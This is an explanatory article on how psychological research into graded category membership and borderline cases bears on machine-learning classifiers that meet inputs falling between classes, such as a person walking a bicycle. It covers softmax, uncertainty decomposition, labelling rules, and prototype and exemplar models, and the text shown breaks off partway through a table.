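# What research on graded categories implies for learned systems that meet things between their classes

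## Things that fall between the classes of a classifier

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to a class, such as "spam" for an email or "car" for a shape on the road. Its developers normally choose the classes before training, and the program can output only classes from this *fixed label set*. A *straddling entity* is something that partly fits two or more classes or lies between them, such as a pickup truck towed backwards, a butterfly with parents of two species, or a person walking a bicycle.

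Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people treat things that fall between categories. Experiments on typicality (how good an example of a category people judge an item to be) led to the finding that membership in many everyday categories comes in degrees. That research bears on classifiers because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on vagueness points out, a trained model also gets its categories from examples rather than from explicit definitions.

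### From raw scores to one label

Take a system on a driverless car whose classes are pedestrian, cyclist, car and other. Its developers train it on camera images to which human annotators have attached one class each. A new image enters as an array of numbers, the inner layers of the network extract features from it, and the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

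$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k$ is the resulting probability. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms sum to one. Suppose that an image of a person walking a bicycle produces these scores:

| Class | Raw score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 2.0 | 0.51 |
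| cyclist | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| car | −1.0 | 0.03 |
| other | −0.5 | 0.04 |

The system outputs "pedestrian", the class with the highest probability, and the close second place of "cyclist" drops out of sight.

Training pushes a classifier towards giving one class all the probability. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training set, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the class $y$ that the annotator chose. It is lowest when that probability is one for every example, whether or not the annotator hesitated.

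Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 8 from all four scores in the table leaves the probabilities unchanged. A split of 0.51 to 0.42 can therefore come from an image that matches two classes well or from one that hardly matches any.

The encyclopedia's entry describes vagueness at more than one point in this procedure. Classes can be nearly tied, or even the top class can have a very low probability, so that the new item seems to belong to no existing category. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called the second problem open texture. Even with only two classes, someone has to choose a threshold, and the choice depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

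### A person walking a bicycle

The four-class system is only slightly simplified. Waymo, the driverless-car company, labels vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in its open dataset of sensor recordings. The documentation for the py123d software library, *Waymo Open Dataset*, lists the classes in the company's companion motion dataset as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other. The example of the person with the bicycle is also realistic. In 2018 an automated test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

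People who write labelling rules have handled such cases in different ways. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) divides humans on the street into "person", for those who would mainly use their legs to move, and "rider", for those who rely on a device. Someone pushing a bicycle, or standing beside one "with both legs on the same side", is labelled "person", and the bicycle has its own class.

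The data-labelling company Scale AI's guidelines, *Private Docs Introduction*, have a separate class, "Pedestrian with Object", for pedestrians pushing a bicycle, a cart or a stroller. The class also includes people on scooters and skateboards, whom the Cityscapes rules count as riders. A more recent driving dataset, *Mixed Signals* (2025), defines a pedestrian as someone traveling on foot and a bicycle as a two-wheeled, pedal-driven vehicle. Neither definition mentions a person pushing a bicycle.

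Two annotators who followed the Cityscapes and Scale AI rules would thus give one sharp photograph different labels, and neither would have misread it.

### Four kinds of difficult input

A low top probability, or a near tie, can have different causes. Chu and Chung (2026) separate several of them in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*. Their classifier sorts wafer maps, the round diagrams that show which chips on a silicon disc failed a test, into nine classes such as Center, Donut and Scratch. Their distinctions also apply to road users with little change.

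Something may seem to fall between classes because the evidence is poor. A pedestrian at the far end of a dark street is clearly a pedestrian to anyone standing nearby, but the blurred image has too few pixels to show this.

Something that lies between two classes and is a clear member of neither is a *borderline case*. One example is a person with one foot on a pedal who pushes off the ground with the other and glides between pushes. Chu and Chung use the term "boundary ambiguity" for the equivalent in wafers. They report that the creators of their benchmark had already found some wafers labelled Center that could just as reasonably have been labelled Donut.

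Both classes may also be present at once, in a *compound entity*, a thing made of parts or roles from two classes. The person walking a bicycle is one example, since both a whole person and a whole bicycle are present. On wafers, the counterpart is a mixed-type defect, in which two failure patterns appear on the same wafer. Chu and Chung consider more than one label appropriate for such defects.

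Finally, an object may belong to none of the classes, such as a mattress on the road. An "other" class helps less than one might expect, because the network learns it from the miscellaneous objects in its training set, and an object unlike those can score highest in any class.

Chu and Chung mention unreliable labels too, but there the fault lies in the training data and the input itself may be quite easy.

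### What more evidence can settle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry distinguishes between relative and absolute borderline cases. A *relative* borderline case is unclear only given some means of checking. For example, onlookers may be unable to tell whether a boy is obese, so his mother calculates his body mass index. Similarly, some murder inquiries stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. An *absolute* borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. Charles Sanders Peirce, who described such cases in 1902, attributed the uncertainty to speakers' "habits of language", which had never fixed an answer, rather than to ignorance of the facts.

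The blurred figure is a relative case because a longer lens, a laser scanner or two more seconds of approach will resolve it. More training images of blurred figures may also help the network make better use of the pixels it has.

The gliding person is different because even a perfect sensor, which would give the speed, the posture and the position of each foot, might not settle whether this is a cyclist. For the person walking a bicycle, we have all the facts from the start.

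More labelled examples change the classifier's output in these cases. If the annotators all followed one rule, the network will learn to apply it with confidence. The rule is a useful convention, but learning it is different from finding out what the person really was.

How much a rule settles depends on whether a term is ambiguous or vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the common distinction between ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, and vague terms, which have one meaning with an unclear edge. "Cyclist" is both. It can mean someone who is riding now or someone who is making a journey by bicycle, and a labelling guide may pick the first sense, which makes the person on foot a pedestrian. But "riding now" is also vague, because it is unclear when riding begins during the second or so that it takes to mount. Picking a sense stays within ordinary usage,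 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, whereas a sharp cut-off replaces the old question with a new one that sounds the same. The Cityscapes clause about legs on the same side of the bicycle is a sensible cut-off of this kind, but the glider is still hard to classify, having both legs on one side while being carried largely by a device.

There is a case against giving up on such questions too early. The question of where a snake's tail begins seems to have no answer until someone thinks to look for the end of the rib cage. The philosopher Israel Scheffler concluded from this that inquiry should never stop on the ground that a word's meaning is indeterminate. This is somewhat useful advice for engineers, because an input that looks borderline in one frame may be clear in the next ten, but it doesn't help with the compound entity.

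### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the standard account, in which aleatoric uncertainty cannot be reduced without changing how the observations are made, while epistemic uncertainty shrinks, in principle, with more training data.

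The most common way to measure the two starts from entropy, a number that is zero when one class has all the probability and that grows as the probability spreads out. An even split between two classes has an entropy of $\log 2$. Developers train several networks on the same data $D$, average their outputs for an input $x$, and divide the entropy of the average into two terms:

$$H[Y \mid x, D] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[Y; \theta \mid x, D]$$

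$Y$ is the label and $\theta$ is the weights of one network. The first term is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between label and weights, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ and counts as epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give pedestrian 0.5 and cyclist 0.5, the total is $\log 2$, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives pedestrian a probability of 1 and the other gives cyclist a probability of 1, their averaged prediction is the same even split and the total is still $\log 2$, but all of it is epistemic.

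Suppose the annotators have no rule for people walking bicycles, and label half of them pedestrians and half cyclists. With enough such data, every network will give a nearly even split, and the formula will count the uncertainty as aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) also classifies it this way, listing class overlap beside label noise. That is correct for predicting the next annotator's label. But if the developers adopt the Cityscapes rule, relabel the images and train again, both terms fall towards zero, although the person, the bicycle and the camera have not changed. The formula had measured the variation in the labels. *JUCAL* also notes that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink when developers measure additional features of the input. This is why a better sensor helps with the blurred figure, but it doesn't apply to the person with the bicycle, where no feature is missing.

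Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that a vague word has an exact boundary and that doubt about borderline cases comes from speakers not knowing where it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this view controversial and favors a mixed account, in which the doubt comes partly from open meaning and partly from imperfect knowledge. Even if Williamson is right, training data cannot reveal the boundary, because the people who supply the labels do not know it either.

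So vagueness about where a class ends doesn't fit well as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and the distinction has other problems. A coin toss is the textbook example of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty is aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet no amount of the kind of data met in deployment removes it, while a single observation of another kind does. An absolute borderline case is even harder to resolve, because no other kind of observation would help.

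The scheme has a different problem with foreign objects. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained five networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then added photographs of house numbers to the test so that they made up one image in five. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many ordinary ambiguous photographs, and the epistemic term was not systematically higher for the foreign images. Aldomà and colleagues propose a third quantity, domain uncertainty, for whether the training data covered that kind of input at all. This would help with the mattress, but it would do little for a person walking a bicycle, which is a common sight in cities and quite likely to appear in the training set.

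### Four possible responses

A system that meets the person with the bicycle can respond in four ways.

- A *forced single label* gives every input exactly one class, normally the highest-scoring one, so the output here is "pedestrian".
- *Hedged membership* gives the entity partial or multiple membership, for instance pedestrian and cyclist together, or each to some degree.
- A *fallback label* is a broader class that the system gives when no specific class has enough support; ETSI's *s4auto:P2Bicyclist*, an entry in a European standards body's vocabulary for vehicle data, places bicycle users under one such class, "VulnerableRoadUser".
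- *Abstention* is declining to give a label, usually by passing the case to another system or to a person.

One system can use several of these methods. Chu and Chung's system returns one class when a wafer's class is clear, returns two when the leading candidates are known to resemble each other, and sends the remaining wafers to an engineer.

The appropriate response depends on what has to happen next. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on categorization, a person unsure whether a fruit is an apple can still infer that it is edible, but a driver approaching a street sign has to decide whether it is a stop sign.

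## Experiments on graded membership

### The classical view

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers, linguists and psychologists mostly assumed that a category has a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. A grandmother, for example, is a woman whose child is a parent. Every woman who meets the conditions is fully a grandmother, and nobody else is one at all. Smith and Medin (1981) call this the classical view. They found it in linguistics and in psychologists' experiments on how people learn concepts, but they admit they may not have been faithful to the spirit of all their sources. In their influential 1956 book, Bruner, Goodnow and Austin mainly studied the strategies people use to find the relevant features, and they gave a chapter to concepts with a probabilistic structure.

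On the classical view, a person who cannot decide whether an olive is a fruit must be missing some fact about olives or about the definition of "fruit". Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in 1953 that many words have no such definition. For example, the activities we call games need not share any one feature. Each has something in common with some of the others, as relatives do when two have the same nose and two have the same walk. Wittgenstein called this a family resemblance.

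### Typicality ratings

In a study published in 1973, Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave students the names of several categories with a few members of each and asked them to rate how good an example each member was, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7. Apples averaged 1.3 as fruit, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. In 1975 she published ratings for much longer lists, with 50 to 60 items in each category. Chairs and sofas were at the top of the furniture list and telephones were near the bottom.

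Rosch also timed people as they judged sentences such as "A robin is a bird" to be true or false, and they were faster when the item had been rated a good example of its category.

Rosch's experiments showed that typicality is graded and that it affects more than people's opinions about typicality, but they did not show that membership is graded. People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, although they take longer to agree about penguins.

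### Family resemblance

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) is a study of the source of these differences. It used 20 items from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), ranging from the best examples to the worst. Among the vehicles, cars ranked first, bicycles seventh, wheelchairs twelfth and elevators last. Four hundred students each listed the attributes of six items, one from every category, with a minute and a half per item. For a bicycle, a student might write that it has two wheels and pedals and that people ride it. Two judges then deleted plainly false attributes and added ones that the students had listed for some items but overlooked for others.

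Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a family resemblance score. If $A_i$ is the set of attributes of item $i$, and $n_a$ is the number of items in the category, from 1 to 20, that have attribute $a$, the score is

$$F_i = \sum_{a \in A_i} n_a$$

An attribute that all 20 items share adds 20 to each item's score, and an attribute that only one item has adds 1 to that item's. Since nobody knew whether an attribute's psychological weight grows in equal steps with the number of items that share it, they also computed a version that replaces $n_a$ with $\ln n_a$, so that unique attributes add nothing.

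The items' scores correlated strongly with how good an example people had rated each one. The attributes gave little support to the classical view. Four of the categories had only one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were often useless as definitions.

Rosch and Mervis also expected good examples of one category to have little in common with other categories, and their correlations supported this. Tomatoes appear in two of their lists, twelfth among the vegetables and nineteenth among the fruits. On this account, a person walking a bicycle should be a rather poor example of either a pedestrian or a cyclist, because they have attributes of both.

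With natural categories, researchers could measure only correlations, because people had learned both the categories and the attributes long before. They therefore made up categories of letter strings, in which they could control how many letters each string shared with the others. People learned strings with greater family resemblance more easily, identified them faster afterwards and rated them as more typical.

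### The same question twice

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked about membership itself. They tested 64 Princeton undergraduates in three groups. Thirty were given 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit, and answered yes or no to whether the item belonged to the category. They judged all the pairs again about four weeks later. Another 24 rated the typicality of the items on a ten-point scale.

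The remaining ten looked for pairs in which only some instances of the item belong to the category. Such pairs would have confused the results, because a person might think of one sort of hammer in the first session and another sort in the second. The published data exclude any pair that at least one of the ten picked.

Everyone agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, roughly a third of the answers went against the majority, and many people changed their answers between sessions. Across all the pairs, including the easy ones, people repeated their earlier answer about 88 percent of the time.

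Votes on single items could be close. In one list, the most typical item had a rating of 9.42 out of 10, and only 2 percent of answers went against the majority. Another item in the list had a rating of 8.04, which is still high, but only 47 percent of answers counted it as a member.

The second session matters because disagreement between people is compatible with the classical view. The psychologist James Hampton, in *Concepts and Natural Language*, gives the example of a population in which 60 percent firmly believe that a tomato is a fruit and 40 percent firmly deny it. Each of them would give the same answer every time, whereas McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants changed some of their answers between sessions. Carelessness is a poor explanation, since careless people would also have changed their answers about chairs and cucumbers. Bad viewing conditions cannot explain the changes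 either, because the participants read words and saw no images.

Differences in belief do play some part, since people agreed with their own earlier answers more than with each other. Koriat and Sorka (2015) list several later studies that also found inconsistency between people and within one person.

### How context moves the boundary

The linguist William Labov found in a 1973 study that a boundary can also shift with the situation. He drew a series of cup-like vessels, from one about as wide as it was deep to one about two and a half times as wide, and asked people to name them. As the vessels got wider, "cup" gradually gave way to "bowl". People switched to "bowl" at a narrower width when he asked them to imagine the vessels full of mashed potatoes, and at a greater width when he asked them to imagine coffee.

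Labov put this into a formula. People reliably use "cup" as long as the ratio of width to depth differs from 1 by no more than $r_b$, where

$$r_b = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_v$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is a positive number if the vessel has feature $i$, and zero if it doesn't. The features include having one handle, being made of an opaque, glassy material, and being used for hot liquid food. A wider vessel can therefore count as a cup if it has a handle. Beyond $r_b$, use of the word "cup" varies.

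If context has this much influence, people may be inconsistent only because experimenters give them no context and they imagine a different one each time. Hampton describes an experiment with Danièle Dubois and Wenchi Yeh that tested this. Some participants imagined advising a government agency, for example on tax and import rules. Others put items where people would expect to find them, and a third group received no purpose.

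The purposes made almost no difference. Answers went against the majority 18.0 percent of the time in the government task, 17.1 percent in the practical one and 18.6 percent without a purpose, and people were no more consistent when they returned some weeks later. One exception was a task about a department store's stock, which made people less willing to count refrigerators as furniture, presumably because stores sell them with the electrical goods. A context may move the boundary when it brings a particular scene to mind, like Labov's mashed potatoes, and a stated purpose alone may do little.

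Labelling instructions that explain what the labels are for will probably not make annotators agree about intermediate items. A rule for the particular case, such as the Cityscapes clause that makes someone pushing a bicycle a "person", should produce more agreement.

### From typicality to the probability of a yes

McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected typicality ratings and yes-or-no answers about membership from separate groups. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) compared the two for 482 items in 17 categories. He reasoned that if people judge membership by an item's similarity to their idea of the category, and typicality measures the same similarity, a more typical item should never receive fewer yes answers than a less typical one.

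The data mostly followed a threshold curve. The probability of a yes answer stayed near zero for very untypical items, climbed steeply through the middle of the scale and levelled off near one. After Hampton corrected for differences between the lists, typicality alone accounted for about 86 percent of the variance in that probability. Some of this fit came from items with obvious answers, such as whether a car is an animal. But when he kept only the 324 items with between 5 and 95 percent yes answers, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was still 0.85.

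Some categories fitted much better than others. The correlation was 0.98 for the borderline birds but only 0.68 for the borderline fish. Fish with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 received anywhere from 20 to 90 percent yes answers.

Hampton found 36 items that were far from the curve and suggested four explanations for them.

| Suggested explanation | More yes answers than typicality predicts | Fewer yes answers than typicality predicts |
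|---|---|---|
| People rate unfamiliar things as untypical | lamprey (fish), sampan (ship) | |
| Appearance counts more for typicality than for membership | tomato, olive (fruit) | whale, porpoise, seal (fish) |
| The item is a part, a product or something else associated with members | | orange juice (fruit), fever (disease), egg (animal) |
| The item fits better in a rival category | | refrigerator (furniture), bracelet (clothing) |

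To test the explanations, he asked 20 University of Chicago students to go through all the items and mark those that were unfamiliar, members or non-members only "technically speaking", parts or associated things, or better examples of another category. The first three explanations held up over the whole set. Together with typicality, they accounted for 81 percent of the variance among the 324 borderline items. Rival categories made a difference only for artifacts. This makes sense, since a knife can be a tool, a weapon and a kitchen utensil, while few animals belong to two kinds at once.

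Hampton acknowledges that he chose the explanations after seeing the outliers, which risks explaining noise. Some reliable variation also remained unexplained. Still, the finding about rival categories is relevant to classifiers. According to Hampton, people may think a hammer is quite a typical weapon and still refuse to call it one, because it fits better among tools. Softmax makes categories compete in every decision, even for things that people would happily put in two categories.

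### Ideals and goals

Rosch and Mervis had explained typicality by what the members of a category have in common. Lawrence Barsalou showed in 1985 that this is only part of the explanation. In a category formed for a purpose, such as things to eat on a diet, the best example would have no calories, although nearly all the foods dieters eat have some. Typicality here depends on closeness to an ideal at the end of a scale rather than to the average member. Barsalou found that closeness to the ideal and how often people had met an item as a member of the category predicted typicality in such categories better than resemblance to the other members did.

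Ideals also mattered for ordinary categories, since people's typicality ratings of vehicles and weapons depended partly on how well each item does its job. Barsalou also described an experiment with Sewell in which people took the point of view of someone else, such as a suburban housewife or a farmer, and their typicality rankings of vehicles and foods changed markedly. So typicality ratings measure similarity to a category only roughly, and they vary with the rater's point of view and purpose.

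### The odd-number objection

In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman raised the main objection to using typicality as evidence. They repeated Rosch's rating task with categories that have exact definitions. Participants rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, with averages of 1.6 and 3.7 on the seven-point scale. They also rated a mother a better example of a female than a comedienne.

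They also asked people directly whether membership in these categories can be a matter of degree. Everyone said that a number cannot be odd to a degree, but they still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. People therefore give graded ratings even when membership is all or nothing, so Rosch's ratings cannot show that membership in fruit or furniture is graded. Participants disagreed about everyday categories. About a quarter thought that membership was all or nothing for vehicles, and 43 percent thought so for fruit.

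The objection is weaker against McCloskey and Glucksberg, who asked about membership and found inconsistent answers. But inconsistent answers don't prove that membership is graded. Gary Lupyan reported in 2013 that educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, whose sides all have different lengths. The people who reject the scalene triangle are wrong, because "triangle" has an exact definition. The answers about bookends are evidence of graded membership only if "furniture" has no comparable definition. The attribute lists that Rosch and Mervis collected make this plausible but don't prove it.

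Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith gave a more general version of the objection in 1997. Robins and penguins are both fully birds, so each has a degree of membership of 1, but robins are more typical. Typicality and membership must therefore be different functions, and Osherson and Smith concluded that different psychological processes underlie them. They added that membership cannot exceed 1, whereas typicality may have no upper limit. For example, a bully who becomes more hateful also becomes a more typical bully, and this need not stop at any point.

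### One scale or two processes

Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, accepts that typicality and membership are different functions but rejects the conclusion that they come from different processes. On his account, both depend on how similar the item is to the category. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at zero until similarity reaches a borderline region, rises to one across that region and stays there. Robins and penguins are both past the region, so both are full members of the bird category, but robins are more typical because they are more similar to it. He compares this to a teacher who gives pass-or-fail grades and differentiated marks on the same basis. Some students do far better than a pass requires, but that doesn't mean passing is based on something else.

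The reply shows that graded typicality and all-or-nothing membership can come from one source, but not that they always do, and there is evidence that they sometimes diverge. In an experiment Lance Rips published in 1989, people imagined an object halfway in size between a member of a category that hardly varies and a member of one that varies a lot. One example was a round object halfway between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza. Across a set of such problems, 63 percent assigned the object to the variable category, such as pizza, but 69 percent thought it more similar to the fixed one.

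Hampton's 1998 paper offers an explanation for why an object can be more similar to a quarter than to a pizza and still be classed as a pizza. An object must be very similar to the standard coin to count as a quarter, while the threshold for pizzas is lower. Hampton also cites a repeat of the original experiment in which the effect appeared only when participants had to think aloud.

In another experiment, Rips told people about a creature that began life looking like a bird and came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of the creature's life cycle, they judged the young form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. The appearances were the same in both stories, so a difference in thresholds cannot explain the reversal. Hampton criticizes the design,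 partly because the same people made all three judgments and partly because they could not say that the creature had changed from one kind into another. He still concedes that, pending a replication, such cases seem to break the usual link between similarity and category membership.

The single scale works well as a first approximation for everyday categories. It works worst where people believe a hidden fact decides membership, as they do more often with living things than with artifacts.

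### Animals and artifacts

A yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a person who is sure that a tomato is partly a fruit from one who thinks it must be either a fruit or not and doesn't know which. In a 2004 study described in Hampton's chapter, Zachary Estes tried to separate these attitudes by letting people call an item a clear member, a partial member or a clear non-member, and then asking how confident they were on a ten-point scale. People chose "partial" more often for artifacts, such as clothing and ships, than for biological kinds, and they were also more confident about artifacts. Within each group, however, people were less confident about the items that received more "partial" answers, so the method did not fully separate the two attitudes.

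In 1995, Charles Kalish described two visitors to a zoo who disagree about what kind of animal they are looking at, and asked people whether one of them must be wrong or both could be right. People were more likely to treat classification as a matter of fact for animals than for artifacts, but a substantial minority thought that the classification of animals could be a matter of opinion.

*A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* reports two studies that addressed the odd-number objection. In one, people rated the same items for both typicality and membership, so they could call something a poor example but a full member. The other tested whether people treat disagreements about graded categories differently from disagreements about all-or-none ones. The results gave some support to graded membership for animals as well as artifacts, though less than the early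 work on typicality had seemed to offer.

People do not apply biological facts very consistently. Hampton had earlier told participants about an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved just like a horse after a special diet. Only a third said it was really a zebra. The result is not decisive, because some of the others may have believed that a diet can change an animal's nature.

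His Chicago students had similar trouble with fish. Some called sharks, stingrays, seahorses, lampreys and tadpoles "only technically" fish, while others called the same animals "technically not" fish. They seem to have agreed that a technical answer existed, but not on what it was. Annotators who appeal to an expert definition may be doing the same thing, and their confidence doesn't show that they know the definition.

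None of these experiments included cyclists or pedestrians. People probably treat these categories more like artifacts than like animals, because they are roles that depend on human conventions and have no hidden biological basis.

### Annotators as participants

A labelled dataset resembles McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment without its second session. Several annotators choose a class for the same image, and the developers usually keep the majority's choice and tend to treat the minority's answers as errors.

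Hampton distinguishes four reasons why people's answers might vary. People may hold different beliefs about the category or the item, guess because they do not know the facts, or imagine different contexts. Their judgments may also be partly random, because they recall different attributes on different occasions and weight them differently. He thinks this randomness is the main reason, since differences in belief cannot explain why individuals change their answers, and supplying contexts hardly made people more consistent. Offering an "unsure" option did not make them more consistent either.

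On this account, each annotator's answer about an intermediate item is partly random, and the probability of a yes is a property of the item. The experiment with Dubois and Yeh gives some support to this. Individuals changed about one answer in ten, yet the proportion of yes answers for each item had an average reliability coefficient of 0.99. The clear members and non-members in the lists raise that figure, so the proportions for intermediate items alone would be somewhat less reliable.

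Suppose that 60 percent of all possible annotators would label a certain image "cyclist". If $n$ of them label it independently, the standard error of the observed proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 60 percent estimate is about 15 percentage points with ten annotators and 5 with a hundred. Hiring more annotators makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards 100 percent, so it won't give a developer a clear verdict.

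Annotators may also split because the image is poor or they are in a hurry. A developer can find out more by having the same people label the same images again some weeks later. If individuals repeat their answers and still disagree with each other, they are probably following different rules, and a clearer guideline may resolve the disagreement. If they change their answers on the images that divided the group but not on the easy ones, the images that divided them probably show intermediate cases.

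Class labels also don't distinguish typicality from membership. Someone riding a recumbent bicycle, who lies back with the pedals in front, is an atypical cyclist but still a cyclist. The person walking a bicycle may be only partly a cyclist. A classifier trained mainly on people riding ordinary bicycles could give both a middling score, and developers couldn't tell the two cases apart from a single class label per image. They would have to ask annotators both whether the person in each image is a cyclist and how typical a cyclist they are.

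## How prototype and exemplar models turn similarity into membership

In Hampton's account, typicality and membership both depend on similarity, but the account doesn't specify what people compare an item with. In a *prototype model*, they compare it with a summary of the category, such as its average member or a list of its usual attributes. In an *exemplar model*, they compare it with the individual members they remember and add up the similarities. The two models can put the same straddling entity in different classes.

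### The threshold model

According to Hampton, a person deciding whether an olive is a fruit judges how similar olives are to the fruit prototype and answers yes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies from person to person and from one occasion to the next, and so do people's ideas of olives and of fruit. If $S$ is the item's average similarity, $\tau$ is the average threshold, and all the variation together is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

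$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{S - \tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one. An item exactly at the average threshold gets a yes half the time. An item one standard deviation above it gets a yes 84 percent of the time, and at three standard deviations nearly everyone says yes. Hampton fitted this threshold curve to McCloskey and Glucksberg's data.

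The curve never quite reaches zero or one, which has an odd consequence. Mountains resemble furniture in being physical objects, so they would be furniture to some tiny degree. Hampton therefore prefers a function for membership, $M$, that does reach both ends. If $S_L$ and $S_H$ are the lower and upper limits of the borderline region and $S_T$ is the point halfway between them, then

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & S \le S_L \\[4pt] 2\left(\dfrac{S - S_L}{S_H - S_L}\right)^2 & S_L < S \le S_T \\[10pt] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{S_H - S}{S_H - S_L}\right)^2 & S_T < S < S_H \\[8pt] 1 & S \ge S_H \end{cases}$$

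With limits of 4 and 8, an item with a similarity of 5 has a membership of 0.125, and one with a similarity of 7 has 0.875. The curve flattens out as it approaches each limit, so membership doesn't jump where the clear members begin. The limits also vary between people and occasions, and nobody can state them exactly.

Every category has its own prototype and threshold, so an item can pass several thresholds or none, and its membership values need not sum to one. A person walking a bicycle might have a membership of 0.6 in pedestrian and 0.5 in cyclist, while a mattress on the road has zero in both.

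Hampton acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why people can often tell that a case is borderline. On any single occasion the similarity is either above or below the threshold, so each person should have a firm answer. In a study he presented in 2004, participants could call an item an intermediate case and then choose a reason. Their choices were evenly divided among ignorance, ambiguous terms, and doubt about whether the category was meant broadly or narrowly. Hampton suggests that people also estimate how far other speakers would agree with them, and call a case borderline when they expect no consensus.

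### The exemplar model

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that a new item calls to mind the stored items that resemble it, and that people classify it by the labels of those items, without using a summary of the category. They allowed that people may have general knowledge about categories, but denied that it influences these judgments separately from the remembered examples.

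Robert Nosofsky, a psychologist at Indiana University, extended the model in 1986 to features that vary continuously. Each item is a point in a psychological space, and its similarity to another item falls off exponentially with the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

The constant $c$ sets how fast similarity falls. The probability that people put item $i$ in class A is then its summed similarity to the members of A, divided by its summed similarity to the members of all classes:

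$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} s_{ij}}{\sum_{K} \sum_{k \in K} s_{ik}}$$

Medin and Schaffer's original version uses similarities instead of distances. Each feature on which two items differ has a similarity between 0 and 1, and people multiply these numbers. The exponential also multiplies similarities when distances add across features, because $e^{-c(d_1 + d_2)} = e^{-c d_1} \times e^{-c d_2}$. One large difference can therefore outweigh any number of resemblances. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks like a human being in many ways, but nobody takes it for one because it isn't alive.

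Multiplication also gives close matches extra weight. If each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity by 0.3, an item that differs from one stored member in one feature and from another in three has a summed similarity of $0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327$. An item that differs from both in two features has a summed similarity of only $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$, although both items average two mismatches.

The model also includes attention. Differences in a feature reduce similarity more when people attend to that feature, so two items can be very similar for one purpose and very different for another.

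### An item that the models classify differently

Suppose the members of two categories differ in only one measurement. Category A has members at 0 and 10, category B has members at 7 and 9, and a new item lies at 5.

If the prototype is the average member, A's prototype is at 5 and B's is at 8. The new item is 0 away from A's prototype and 3 away from B's, so the prototype model puts it in A, as a perfect example.

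The exemplar model, with $c = 1$, gives these sums:

$$\text{A: } e^{-5} + e^{-5} \approx 0.013 \qquad \text{B: } e^{-2} + e^{-4} \approx 0.154$$

The probability of B is $0.154 / 0.167$, or about 0.92. A smaller $c$ lowers this probability, but B always remains the more likely category. At $c = 0.1$, the probability of B is 0.55.

The better answer depends on whether category A is likely to have other members between the two known ones at 0 and 10. If A consists of two separate groups, its average may describe nothing that exists. For example, some cyclists sit upright and others ride recumbent bicycles, but few adopt the half-reclined posture that is the average of the two. If 0 and 10 are instead the ends of a continuous range, as with small and large pizzas, an item at 5 could easily be another member. People sometimes reason this way, as in Rips's experiment with the quarter and the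 pizza.

### Fitting both classes and fitting neither

The exemplar model's ratio has a weakness when an item is far from everything. In each row of the following table, A and B both have two members, and $c$ is 1.

| Distance to both members of A | Distance to both members of B | Probability of A | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
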